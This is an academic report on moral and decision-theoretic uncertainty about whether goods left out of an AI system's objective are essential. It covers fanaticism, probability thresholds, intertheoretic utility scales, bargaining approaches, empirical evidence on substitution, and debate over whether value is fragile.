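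The restricted principle has some independent support. If the person learned exactly how much good exists elsewhere, she would face the same two options with a constant added to both, whatever the amount. Wilkinson argues that she should therefore rank them now as she would then. This seems reasonable, but he extends the result to any two options with different expected values. The extended result covers vast losses, but it also rules out nearly all aversion to risk about total value. Someone who would accept a sure loss of 100 lives to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 9,900 therefore has a reason to reject the principle, even if she has no view about tiny probabilities.

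These arguments are also hard to use to defend a credence in essential values. Both rely on value adding up across places, whereas on the essential account losing y matters so much because hardly any is left. If a distant galaxy contains as much y as this one and people count the total, the system reduces y from 2 to 1.01, and the loss is about half a point instead of 99. Whether y is essential would then depend on events far away, which the Egyptology argument rules out. An essential value avoids this problem only if every community needs its own supply, which is true of food but less obvious for knowledge or the existence of a species.

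### Fanatical about losses but not about gains

Rejecting fanaticism about gains does not always rule it out for losses. Russell gives an example in which n happy lives have utility −2^(−n). Each extra happy life adds half as much utility as the one before, and utility never rises above zero, so no prize is large enough to justify a gamble with a very small chance of winning it. Adding a known number of distant lives, such as those of ancient Egyptians, multiplies every utility by the same factor and so leaves all rankings unchanged.

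If n can be negative, to represent unhappy lives, the same formula has no lower limit. One unhappy life has a utility of −2, and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of thirty unhappy lives is therefore worse than one unhappy life for certain. Russell proves more generally that if known distant events never matter, and some other fairly standard principles hold, then people must be fanatical about gains, losses or both.

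The essential account in the two-good example is lopsided in the same way. People who think that each extra unit of a good matters less than the last may therefore be committed to fanaticism about losses, even if they find fanaticism about gains absurd.

### A permissive middle ground

The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a less demanding view, on which stochastic dominance is the only rule for comparing gambles. On this view, a small sure loss and a tiny chance of a vast loss are usually incomparable when considered alone, so a person may choose either. But uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make one option dominate the other, as in the example with the sure loss of 1 point.

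The smaller the chance of a vast loss, the more uncertain a person must be about the amount of good elsewhere before they are required to accept a small sure loss to avoid it. If that amount follows an exponential distribution, they must prefer a sure loss of 1 point to a 1 per cent chance of a vast loss when the mean is at least about 100 points. For a one-in-a-billion chance, the mean has to be at least a billion. This gives a principled reason to treat modest and tiny probabilities differently without a sharp cut-off.

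In practice, the difference may not help the critics much, because people who reject fanaticism may still have to act on many long shots. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's estimate that people are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets to make many gambles compulsory at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. That estimate is for gains and requires the background to include a real chance that distant events are very bad, whereas for losses it must include a real chance that they are very good.

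Below that level, his view permits either choice. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because it does not make the fanatical option worse. It might still satisfy someone who only wants to be allowed to run the system despite a one-in-a-trillion worry.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Smith and Monton each propose the simpler remedy of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Smith argues that no decision rule can demand perfect precision, so people must be free to treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too, so people could also ignore probabilities below twice the threshold, then three times, until they could ignore all probabilities.

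Monton argues that a person lives only once and so cannot expect her long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters many people make separate decisions, so the gains and losses average out across them. This reply is weaker for omitted values because the risks are not independent. If a thousand AI systems each leave out y, then y is essential either in all thousand cases or in none.

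A threshold also requires a rule for what counts as one possibility. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 per cent and a person has a 10 per cent credence that y is essential, spread evenly over 200 different elasticities. Each has a credence of 0.05 per cent, so she would ignore all of them, and so ignore the whole 10 per cent. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this with what they call tail discounting. A person sets aside the worst outcomes whose combined probability falls below the threshold, does the same with the best ones, and uses these extremes only to break ties.

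Tail discounting removes the runaway expected loss that comes from ever steeper accounts. In the earlier example, a person with a 1 per cent credence in an elasticity of ½ got most of her expected loss of about 31 points from a one-in-a-million credence in an elasticity of ⅕. Trimming 0.2 per cent from each end lowers her expected loss to about 1.2 points, roughly 70 per cent of which still comes from the 1 per cent credence. But trimming 2 per cent from each end eliminates the essential accounts and lowers the expected loss to 0.35.

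The argument at 1 per cent therefore holds under some thresholds and not others. Wilkinson cites experiments that count against a threshold as high as 1 per cent. In one, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He calls such attitudes foolish, which seems right.

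Wherever the threshold lies, a tiny change in credence near it can greatly change the expected loss. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 per cent and y can fall to a billionth of its starting level. At a credence of 0.0999 per cent, essentiality adds nothing to the expected loss, but at 0.1001 per cent it adds about 1,000 points. Nobody knows their own credence that accurately. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that a long shot just above the threshold is about as objectionable as one just below it, so no threshold rules out only the objectionable long shots. A vague threshold might soften both problems, but it would give no clear answer for credences near it.

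### A small credence in a fanatical theory

Even someone who thinks fanaticism is false may be unable to avoid making fanatical choices. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who divides her credence among several theories of value, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose that her own preferences also follow expected utility, and that she prefers one option to another whenever every theory she takes seriously rates it at least as good and at least one rates it better. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, and she is fanatical even if her credence in that theory is tiny.

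The result applies directly to losses. If one account of y has no lower limit, any positive weight on it makes her combined utility unbounded below. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and they matter a great deal when the floor is above zero. With a floor of 0.01, the essential account is irrelevant at a weight of one in a million but dominant at 1 per cent. The theorem shows that she is committed to fanaticism in principle, but it doesn't settle whether a 1 per cent credence decides a particular case.

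Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could read this as a reason to stop using expected utility for uncertainty about values. Gustafsson and Torpman defend an alternative, My Favourite Theory, on which a person follows the theory she finds most credible. This would defeat the argument whether she is 1 per cent or 20 per cent sure that a value is essential. But under My Favourite Theory, a person who is 49 per cent sure that a value is essential and 51 per cent sure that it is replaceable should let a machine destroy it for a slight gain. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

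### Vast gains on the other side

A person who gives a tiny credence to a vast loss can also give a tiny credence to a vast gain. Perhaps the extra x is immensely valuable, or perhaps y does great harm that nobody has noticed. If the case for caution rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, an equal chance of an equal benefit cancels it.

In the two-good example, the possible gains and losses are not symmetric. Both accounts make a unit of x worth one point at the start, so if each further unit is worth less than the last, the 1.98 extra units can never add more than 1.98 points. The loss from giving up y, however, grows without limit as the floor falls. To offset a loss of 98 points, each extra unit of x would have to be worth about 50 points, although the units people already have are worth about one each at the margin. If losing y would instead bring a gain of 98 points, the present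 world must already be 98 points worse than it would be without y. People live with y and can look for that harm, but nobody has yet lived without it. A vast hidden harm from y is therefore less credible than a vast hidden loss from its absence, though people have overlooked serious harms before.

The asymmetry weakens if the system can produce x in enormous quantities. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, could support 10^23 people. Suppose x grows a million-fold while y falls to 0.0001. On the substitutable account this is a gain of about 2,000 points, so the expected change is negative only if the credence that y is essential exceeds about 17 per cent. If y falls to a millionth, that threshold drops to 0.2 per cent. Whether the possible loss outweighs the possible gain depends on how far y can fall compared with how far x can rise,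 so we can't assume in advance that the calculation favours caution.

Opposite possibilities rarely cancel exactly. If a person considers a finite number of accounts, and each implies a finite gain or loss, her expected value is defined, and it is zero only if the credences and sizes happen to balance. Beckstead and Thomas treat cancellation between rival theories as highly exceptional. A critic who says that the possibilities cancel therefore needs to name an account on which the system does great good and defend a credence in it.

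If the list of accounts never ends, the expectation can be undefined, as in the Pasadena game. More precise credences would not help, because the problem is the shape of the distribution. Russell reports a more general result by Lauwers that if utilities have no limit, no one can write down a rule that ranks every pair of gambles and satisfies a standard independence axiom.

Long before that point, the credences become too vague to use. Beckstead and Thomas raise this problem for infinite payoffs, where an inconceivably small change in probability can decide a choice, and it applies equally to vast finite ones. No evidence could show whether a person's credence in a vast loss is one in a billion or two in a billion, or whether it exceeds her credence in an equally vast gain. Yet doubling either one could reverse her decision. At credences of several per cent, people can at least argue about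 which is larger by pointing to how people live and what they refuse to trade.

Relying on a modest credence does not remove the problem of tiny credences in extreme outcomes. If a person maximizes expected utility with no limit, a 1 per cent credence in an elasticity of ½ adds 1 point of expected loss, but a one-in-a-million credence in a gain of 50 million points subtracts 50. She needs a way to handle extreme gains and losses before her 1 per cent credence can settle anything. Tail discounting would remove that gain along with the steepest losses, and bounding utility in both directions would limit it.

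### Credences between 1 and 20 per cent

At higher credences the argument needs much smaller losses. At a credence of 1 per cent, the possibility that a value is essential accounts for half of the expected loss if losing an essential value is 99 times as bad as losing a replaceable one. At 20 per cent, four times as bad is enough. The table extends the earlier comparison of four utility scales, with the floor at 0.01, to higher credences.

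| Utility of having c of each good | Share due to essentiality at 1% credence | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (bounded below) | 6% | 24% | 60% |
| log c (unbounded) | 18% | 53% | 84% |
| −1.02 / (c + 0.01) (bounded below) | 63% | 90% | 98% |
| −1/c (unbounded) | 71% | 93% | 98% |

With a credence of 20 per cent, the possibility that the omitted values are essential accounts for most of the expected loss on every scale, including the first, where no loss can exceed 1 point. This doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss, so the charge of fanaticism doesn't apply. Anyone who rejects the result must object either to weighing accounts of value by credence at all, as defenders of My Favourite Theory do, or to how the two accounts are placed on a common scale.

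At a credence of 1 per cent, the conclusion holds only on one of the two steeper scales, and only if any threshold for ignoring probabilities is well below 1 per cent. Neither assumption is fanatical. People insure against risks of 1 per cent, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that extreme attitudes to risk look especially strange when the probabilities are ordinary. But neither assumption follows from the credence alone, so a critic can reject the argument at 1 per cent by defending a gentler scale, without appealing to fanaticism.

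The objection succeeds against the claim that any credence above zero is enough, and against expected losses that come mostly from very steep accounts or from floors near zero. A person who is 1 per cent sure that y is essential, and who finds that nearly all of her expected loss comes from a one-in-a-million account, should not trust the total much. But the part of her expected loss that comes from the 1 per cent account remains when she leaves out the extreme accounts and floors, and on a steep scale it is still larger than everything she expects to lose if y is replaceable.

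## Comparing losses across rival accounts of human value

Adding p·L_E to (1 − p)·L_S requires both losses to be in the same unit. The two-good example set a common unit by giving each good a marginal utility of 1 at the start on both accounts. With a different common scale, the same accounts and credence can lead to a different conclusion. Two people can therefore seem to disagree about the odds, or about fanaticism, when they are using different units.

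### Why utility has no unit

Economists construct a utility function from a person's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if her choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, each outcome can be given a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the highest expected number. If she is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's number is halfway between A's and C's. Multiplying every number by ten, or adding seven to each, gives numbers that represent the same choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for temperatures but the same ordering of differences between them.

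Someone who believes that y is essential will make the same choices whether her utility is 2 − 1/x − 1/y or a thousandth of that. But a 1 per cent credence in the essential account contributes 0.3 per cent of the expected loss if we divide that account's numbers by 1,000, and 99.97 per cent if we multiply them by 1,000.

The same difficulty arises between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. We cannot tell from their utility functions alone whose preference is stronger.

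### Three common scales

Instead of requiring equal marginal utility, one can scale each account so that its best and worst feasible outcomes are one unit apart. On the substitutable account, utility ranges from 0.24, when y is 0.5, to −0.35, when y is 0.01. On the essential account, it ranges from 0.06, when y is 0.88, to −98.3. Dividing each loss by its account's range changes the substitutable loss from 0.35 to 0.59 and the essential loss from 98.3 to just under 1. With a 1 per cent credence in essentiality, the essential account then contributes about 1.7 per cent of the expected loss.

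A third rule gives the accounts equal variance, which is the average squared distance of an option's utility from the mean. This requires a weight for each option, and the table weights every level of y between 0.01 and 1 equally. The table's last column shows where a person with 50 per cent credence in each account would stop the system to maximize expected utility.

| What the accounts share | Loss if substitutable | Loss if essential | Share due to a 1% credence in essentiality | Break-even credence | Level of y at which an evenly split person stops |
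|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility at the start | 0.35 | 98.3 | 74% | 0.35% | 0.80 |
| Variance | 2.99 | 11.2 | 3.6% | 21% | 0.52 |
| Range | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.7% | 37% | 0.51 |

When the two accounts are scaled to equal ranges, someone evenly split between them stops at 0.51, close to the 0.5 where a believer in substitution would stop and far from the 0.88 where a believer in essentiality would. This happens because nine-tenths of the essential account's range lies between y = 0.1 and y = 0.01, so scaling the whole range to one unit makes differences in value above y = 0.1 tiny.

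In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the best argument for equal marginal utility. They say it is natural to hold everything else fixed when two moral views differ on a single issue. For example, if one version of utilitarianism counts only human welfare and another also counts animal welfare, it would be odd to conclude that humans matter less on the second. They also recommend changing one's beliefs as little as new arguments allow. Someone who comes to think that y is essential has no obvious reason to think that a little more x today matters less than she had thought.

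The two accounts of y can be given the same marginal utilities at only one point, and they differ elsewhere. Doubling x, for example, is worth 0.83 on the substitutable account and 0.5 on the essential one. The choice of point affects how much each account contributes to the expected loss. If we match marginal utilities where people have half a unit of each good, a 1 per cent credence that y is essential contributes about 50 per cent of the expected loss from the original outcome. If we match them at two units of each, it contributes 89 per cent.

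MacAskill and colleagues raise the same problem against earlier proposals by the philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. A utilitarian values nine more years at 9 for anyone, while the prioritarian values them at 1 for a 16-year-old and about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. If the two views are matched on the 16-year-old, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are matched on the 64-year-old, it is worth about 17. The present world is a less arbitrary point than most for matching accounts of y, because it is where people make trade-offs, but a richer or poorer generation would get a different scale.

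The case for equal variance is that it gives each theory "equal say", meaning influence in proportion to credence alone. A flat theory, which values all options equally, has no influence on any choice. If each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options, its distance from the nearest flat theory is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that, under equal variance, a slight increase in credence in any theory is worth the same by that theory's own measure.

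The problem with equalising variance is that the result depends on how we weight the options. If we count only options that leave y between 0.9 and 1, a 1 per cent credence in essentiality accounts for about 82 per cent of the expected loss. If we then give the floor a weight of one in a thousand, this share falls to 2.5 per cent. A person would have to decide how typical a disaster is among her options before she could say how bad it is, which seems backwards.

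Researchers also disagree about which options to count. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour counting only the options available in the decision at hand, because nobody can survey all conceivable options. *Statistical normalization methods* favours counting every option a person might ever face, because counting only the available ones can lead to recommending A over B, B over C and C over A.

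### Whether equal ranges answer the argument

Ted Lockhart proposed the equal-range rule for moral theories and compared it to giving each qualified voter one vote. Sepielli replied that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. He thought that if something matters little according to a theory, we should represent it as mattering little.

The rule has a more basic defect as a reply to the dominance argument. It caps every loss at one unit, so a 1 per cent credence can never add more than 0.01 to the expected loss. That credence can supply half the expected loss only if the loss on the other account is about a hundredth of that account's range or less. Changing the essential account's elasticity from ½ to ⅕ raises the loss from losing y from about 98 points to about 25 million. The rescaled loss is still about 1, and the 1 per cent credence still supplies about 1.7 per cent of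 the expected loss. Learning more about how terrible it would be to lose y could therefore make little difference, so the rule assumes what the critic needed to show.

*Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three claims that a person might be making with such a rule, and they fare differently.

She might mean that the worst outcomes really are equally far from the best ones on both accounts. Then someone who thought y essential and learned that it was replaceable should feel little relief, because the loss she feared would shrink only from 1 to 0.59. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a world with 100 humans is worth 100 whether or not animals count, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 if they do. Giving both views the same range would make those 100 humans worth only a fifth as much on the second view as on the first, merely because animals also matter.

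She might instead accept that the essential loss is far larger but think people should choose as if it were not, so that high-stakes theories don't determine every decision. This means rejecting the premise that a person should weigh each loss by her credence in it. The position is coherent, but we would find it hard to accept when the uncertainty is about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody would treat destroying the planet as less bad to stop that hypothesis from dominating the calculation.

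Or she might think that no fact relates the two losses, and that equal ranges are a convention for reaching a decision. This is the strongest reading, because on it the accounts share no scale. But then neither the 1.7 per cent nor the 74 per cent is an estimate of anything. The dominance argument fails, and so does any claim that the expected loss is modest.

Scaling moral theories to equal ranges of value does not reliably stop small credences from dominating. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose best outcome is billions of happy lives and whose worst is billions of lives of agony, and 1 per cent credence in a view that forbids lying absolutely. She can save her family from a murderer at her door only by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as billions of lives of agony on the utilitarian one. Even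 at 1 per cent credence, this outweighs her family's lives, so she must tell the truth.

The same thing can happen in the two-good example. Suppose another machine could deliver 10,000 units of x without touching y. On the substitutable account that is worth 198 points, which widens the account's range so much that the original system's loss falls from 0.59 to about 0.002. The 1 per cent credence now supplies 85 per cent of the expected loss from the original system, although that system has not changed. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every rule of this general kind depends on irrelevant alternatives unless a single theory determines the result.

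The rule also fails when y can reach zero, because the essential account then has an infinite range, which we cannot rescale to one unit.

### What a person prefers and what is valuable

The lack of a common unit for comparing losses is more serious for some kinds of uncertainty than for others. If the uncertainty is about one person's preferences, and neither she nor the system knows whether she could live well without y, her choices between gambles can in principle show how she compares the possibilities.

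Suppose we offer a gamble to a person with a 1 per cent credence that y is essential. If she wins, she gets 0.1 more of x, and if she loses, the system runs until y reaches 0.01. If the rival accounts are scaled to have equal marginal utilities at the start, she should accept only if the chance of losing is below about 7 per cent. If they are scaled to have equal ranges, she should accept a chance of losing of up to about 22 per cent. If she refuses at 15 per cent, the equal-range scale does not describe her preferences.

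However, we cannot work out both the unit and her credence from her choices alone. A person with a 1 per cent credence in the essential account behaves exactly like someone with a credence of about 9 per cent and a unit one-tenth the size. So we also need separate evidence of how likely she thinks it is that she needs y, perhaps from bets whose prizes matter equally to her whether or not she needs it. That evidence is hard to get, but the difficulty is in measuring a person's beliefs.

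If the uncertainty is about what is morally valuable, gambles cannot settle how the losses compare. People's choices between wealth and the survival of a species would show what they believe, not whether they are right. Ross suggested inferring the comparison from judgments about how a morally uncertain person ought to choose. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. They imagine Kate, who has 80 per cent credence in ordinary views about spending money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. We think she should give *because* much more is at stake if Singer is right.

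The same objection is weaker against measuring one person's preferences. Many economists would say that the strength of a preference is just a pattern in her choices, so there is no separate fact that her choices could fail to reflect.

It is unclear which kind of uncertainty matters for omitted values, because that depends on the designer's goal. The uncertainty is about preferences if she wants the system to serve one user, and about morality if she wants it to protect what is worth protecting. If she wants it to serve many people, she must compare Alice's losses with Bob's, and their individual preferences over gambles don't determine how to do that.

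### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way as empirical uncertainty. They call the strength of a person's reasons for an option its *choiceworthiness*. When moral theories are comparable, they argue, a person should choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by her credence in it.

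One objection is that moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a theory is true. One reply is that mathematical truths are necessary too. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. On this view, there is no reason to treat ignorance of moral truths differently.

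Defenders of such comparisons also appeal to hedging. Susan must choose between three medical options and is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of the options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. It seems right to take the third, although she is certain that it is not the best. The evenly split person who stops the system at 0.80 makes the same kind of choice, since 0.80 is not the best place to stop on either account.

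Critics who deny that theories share a unit think that averages across them are meaningless, while others object to the results. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, a person should favour the policy unless she is over 99.9999999916 per cent sure that only the average matters. Hedden thinks this is crazy. MacAskill and colleagues treat such cases as part of the general problem of small probabilities and vast stakes, and admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution to it.

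One argument that units of choiceworthiness exist compares choiceworthiness to mass. If every object in the universe had twice the mass, the ratios between their masses would be the same, but many philosophers think it would still be a different universe. Similarly, two moral theories could rank all gambles identically while one made everything matter twice as much. Someone who used to favour her family might come to care about everyone equally, either by caring about strangers as much as she did about her family or by caring about her family only as much as she did about strangers. Both changes lead to the same choices, but more is at stake after the first.

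On this view, the claim that y is essential has many versions, each with its own unit, and a person should spread her credence over them. This is difficult because the result depends on which account's unit she holds fixed. Suppose she gives equal credence to the scale with equal marginal utility and the scale with equal ranges. Her 1 per cent credence in essentiality contributes 59 per cent of the expected loss if she holds the substitutable account's unit fixed and averages over the essential account's, but 3 per cent if she holds the essential account's unit fixed instead.

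A universal scale would remove the ambiguity, because she could then have credences about the absolute size of each account's unit. But MacAskill and colleagues offer no method for forming those credences beyond intuitions about cases and theoretical argument. Intuition can rule out a unit that is a million times too large, but few people will have reliable intuitions about a factor of about 170, which is the difference between the two scales here and is enough to reverse the conclusion.

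### Parliaments and bargains

Some philosophers try to do without a shared unit of value. In 2009 Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) develops the idea with proportional chances voting, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

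In the version of the example where each unit of y given up yields eight units of x, running the system is a gain on the substitutable account and a disaster on the essential one. At a 10 per cent credence in essentiality, a person who maximizes expected utility with equal marginal utilities should refuse to run it. If the delegates vote without trading, the system runs with a probability of 90 per cent. If they can trade votes, delegates for the essential account could give up their votes on almost everything else to win this one. Such trades require only that each side compare issues by its own standard. But if this is the only decision, delegates for the essential account have no other votes to trade.

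Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply John Nash's bargaining solution. Each party's gain from an option is measured from the *disagreement point*, the outcome if talks fail. The method raises each gain to the power of the credence in that party's theory, multiplies the results, and chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying one theory's utilities by 1,000 increases every option's product by the same factor, so the choice does not change.

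The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail, much as the earlier comparison depended on the choice of unit. If the system stays off when talks fail, the party representing the essential account will accept nothing worse than the starting world, so y must stay above 0.75. With a 1 per cent credence in essentiality, the Nash solution stops the system at about 0.754, and even a credence of one in a billion would keep y above 0.75. If instead each party gets its favourite outcome with a probability equal to the credence in its theory when talks fail, the same 1 per cent credence stops the system at about 0.503, almost exactly where a believer in substitution would stop it.

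In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought that bargaining was somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively judged bargaining inferior overall. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they find that bargaining does much of what its supporters hoped, but that maximizing expected choiceworthiness does too if a structural rule, such as equal variance, sets the scale. They leave open which is better.

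A simpler approach divides resources, rather than decisions, among theories. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it, then lets the theories' representatives bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, by splitting donations among causes that different theories recommend. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities. It seems plausible for her to give those charities 60 per cent of her donations.

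Proportional shares suit causes where a small contribution does a proportionate amount of good, but with an essential value, most of the harm comes from having too little of it. In the two-good world, 1 per cent of all resources provides 0.015 units of y. If the rest goes to x, the loss on the essential account is still about 65 points, so a person who set aside 1 per cent because she thought y might be essential would gain little.

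## How likely it is that an omitted value is essential

Whichever common scale a person adopts, she also needs a credence that the omitted value is essential, and the 1 per cent in the examples was only an illustration. Relevant evidence comes from economists, who have measured what people accept in place of things that are not sold in markets, such as clean rivers or a lower risk of illness, and from psychologists, who have studied the trades that people refuse to consider.

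### What people accept in exchange

In Gollier's model, the amount people will pay for nature's services rises faster with income when other goods are poor substitutes for them, so comparing what richer and poorer people would pay gives an estimate of the elasticity of substitution. Drupp and co-authors pooled several hundred estimates from almost 400 studies of what people say they would pay for these services. Willingness to pay rose by roughly 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, which by Gollier's formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 / 0.8, or about 1.25.

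At that elasticity, replacing nature's services altogether would take a great deal of other goods. The person in the earlier table who lost all 10 of her units of y needed 40 units of x to make up for it at an elasticity of 2, but would need 320 at 1.25. So y is essential unless x can grow thirty-two-fold, though the loss does not rise steeply enough as y falls for a 1 per cent credence to dominate the expected loss.

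A second kind of evidence is the gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would demand to give it up. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that this gap depends on how well other goods can replace the thing. To prevent a fall in y from 10 to 5, the same person would give up at most 5 units of x, whether the elasticity is 2 or ½. She would accept the fall in return for 6.7 extra units of x if the elasticity is 2, but no amount of x would be enough if it is ½.

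John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies of this gap in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*. On average, people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about three for ordinary private goods and about ten for public goods and for health and safety. One explanation is that some goods are hard to replace, but people also dislike parting with things they already own, even a coffee mug. A 1994 experiment by Jason Shogren and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. After repeated auctions, the gap disappeared for sweets and mugs but persisted for the risk of illness from contaminated food. That suggests health is harder to replace than a mug, though it doesn't show that anyone's price for it is infinite.

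### Trades that people refuse

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant, or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. In another, he had to choose which of two children to save. People thought better of him for deliberating a long time over the two children, but worse of him for deliberating a long time between a child and money, even if he saved the child.

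Their anger was directed at the act of weighing, so it is weak evidence of how much money would be enough. A million dollars can also save other patients, and Tetlock found that some opponents of a market in organs softened when they heard that it would save lives that could not be saved any other way. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner similarly reported in 2000 that people who said they would never sacrifice a certain value for any benefit often did so when the harm was small or improbable enough. Many also withdrew the claim when asked to think of counterexamples.

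Some refusals are firmer. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about peace deals that required them to give up something they held sacred. Adding money to the deal made these respondents angrier and more supportive of violence, but adding a symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced their opposition. Perhaps no feasible sum of money could have replaced what they were asked to give up, but the concession partly made up for it. A value that people won't sell is therefore not necessarily essential, since a gain in some value other than money might compensate for its loss.

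A value can also be essential without provoking refusals to trade. People trade water for money at a low price every day because they have plenty, but they would die without any. Surveys almost never cover how people would treat the last 1 per cent of a good. The credence that a value is essential should be close to 1 for bodily needs like food and water. For most other things a designer might leave out, this evidence is compatible with a credence of several per cent but gives little support to a much higher one.

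### The argument that value is fragile

The case for a higher credence rests mainly on thought experiments about worlds that lack a single thing. The best-known ones are in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one perfect experience for the rest of time. Another mind values the feeling of discovery or friendship but does not care whether it has discovered anything or helped a friend. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it cannot enjoy them. He thinks each of these futures would be close to worthless and concludes, "A single blow and all value shatters," though he adds that only some blows would do this.

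In this report's terms, Yudkowsky claims that several human values are essential and that losing any one of them is a total loss. His consciousness example is the most persuasive, although he admits that he doesn't know whether the mind it describes is possible. His boredom example is weaker, because a billion years of repeated bliss may be worth something even if many people would find the repetition a terrible waste.

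Much of the disagreement is about what "fragile" means. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all set some component of value to zero, which tells us little about small errors. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. She suspects that writing such a list seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

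Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. If a future shaped by another person's values would be acceptable, so would a machine whose values fall within the range of human variation. She cannot think of a disastrous utility function that is very close to a human one and that a trained system might plausibly have.

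Maximizing an objective that contains a small error can leave a component missing from the world. The proxy x + y in the two-good example may be a case of this, since it includes both goods but maximizing it still drives y to its minimum. A program that draws typical faces avoids this problem because it does not search for the picture that scores highest as a face.

But the error in x + y is that it values each good along a straight line instead of a curve. If y is essential and a machine learns the right curve for each good, so that y becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce, but gives x twice the weight it should have, the machine stops when y reaches 0.75. This leaves the world exactly as good as it was at the start. The doubled weight loses only the gain that a perfect objective would have brought, whereas the straight line loses 98 points. So the danger depends on whether a learned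 objective gets the value of a good right at levels that its training data never covered.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that discussions of the subject often imagine machines that want only paperclips, which is very far from a slight difference in values. An assistant with a slightly odd idea of honesty or helpfulness may behave much like one with the right idea, unless it searches for extreme outcomes on which the two ideas differ. Carlsmith regards it as an open question how hard a machine must optimize for that to happen. Stuart Armstrong likewise blames single-minded optimization for most of what people fear.

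Leaving something out of an objective may also be harmless. One reply to the online post *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in vast quantities although nobody tries to maximize it. The reply adds that people may want some things, perhaps autonomy, only as a means to others, in which case an objective that includes the ends can omit the means without loss. Theorem 1 does not cover the carbon dioxide example, because cutting emissions does not free resources.

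### Whether a good future needs everything to go right

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue for a more general kind of fragility. They ask how much of the best feasible value humanity would achieve if it survived and became rich but made no special effort to find the best outcome. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth and beyond, and list ways it might still go badly wrong. It might be far too small, it might deny rights to digital minds that deserve them, or its inhabitants might be content without having knowledge or friendship.

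The model treats the value of the future as a product of separate factors. If five factors each fall at random between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, but the expected value of their product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and the chance of scoring at least half that is about 1.5 per cent. The model also makes every factor essential. If each of the five stands at 0.8, the product is about 0.33. If one then falls to 0.1, the product cannot exceed 0.1, even if the others rise to 1.

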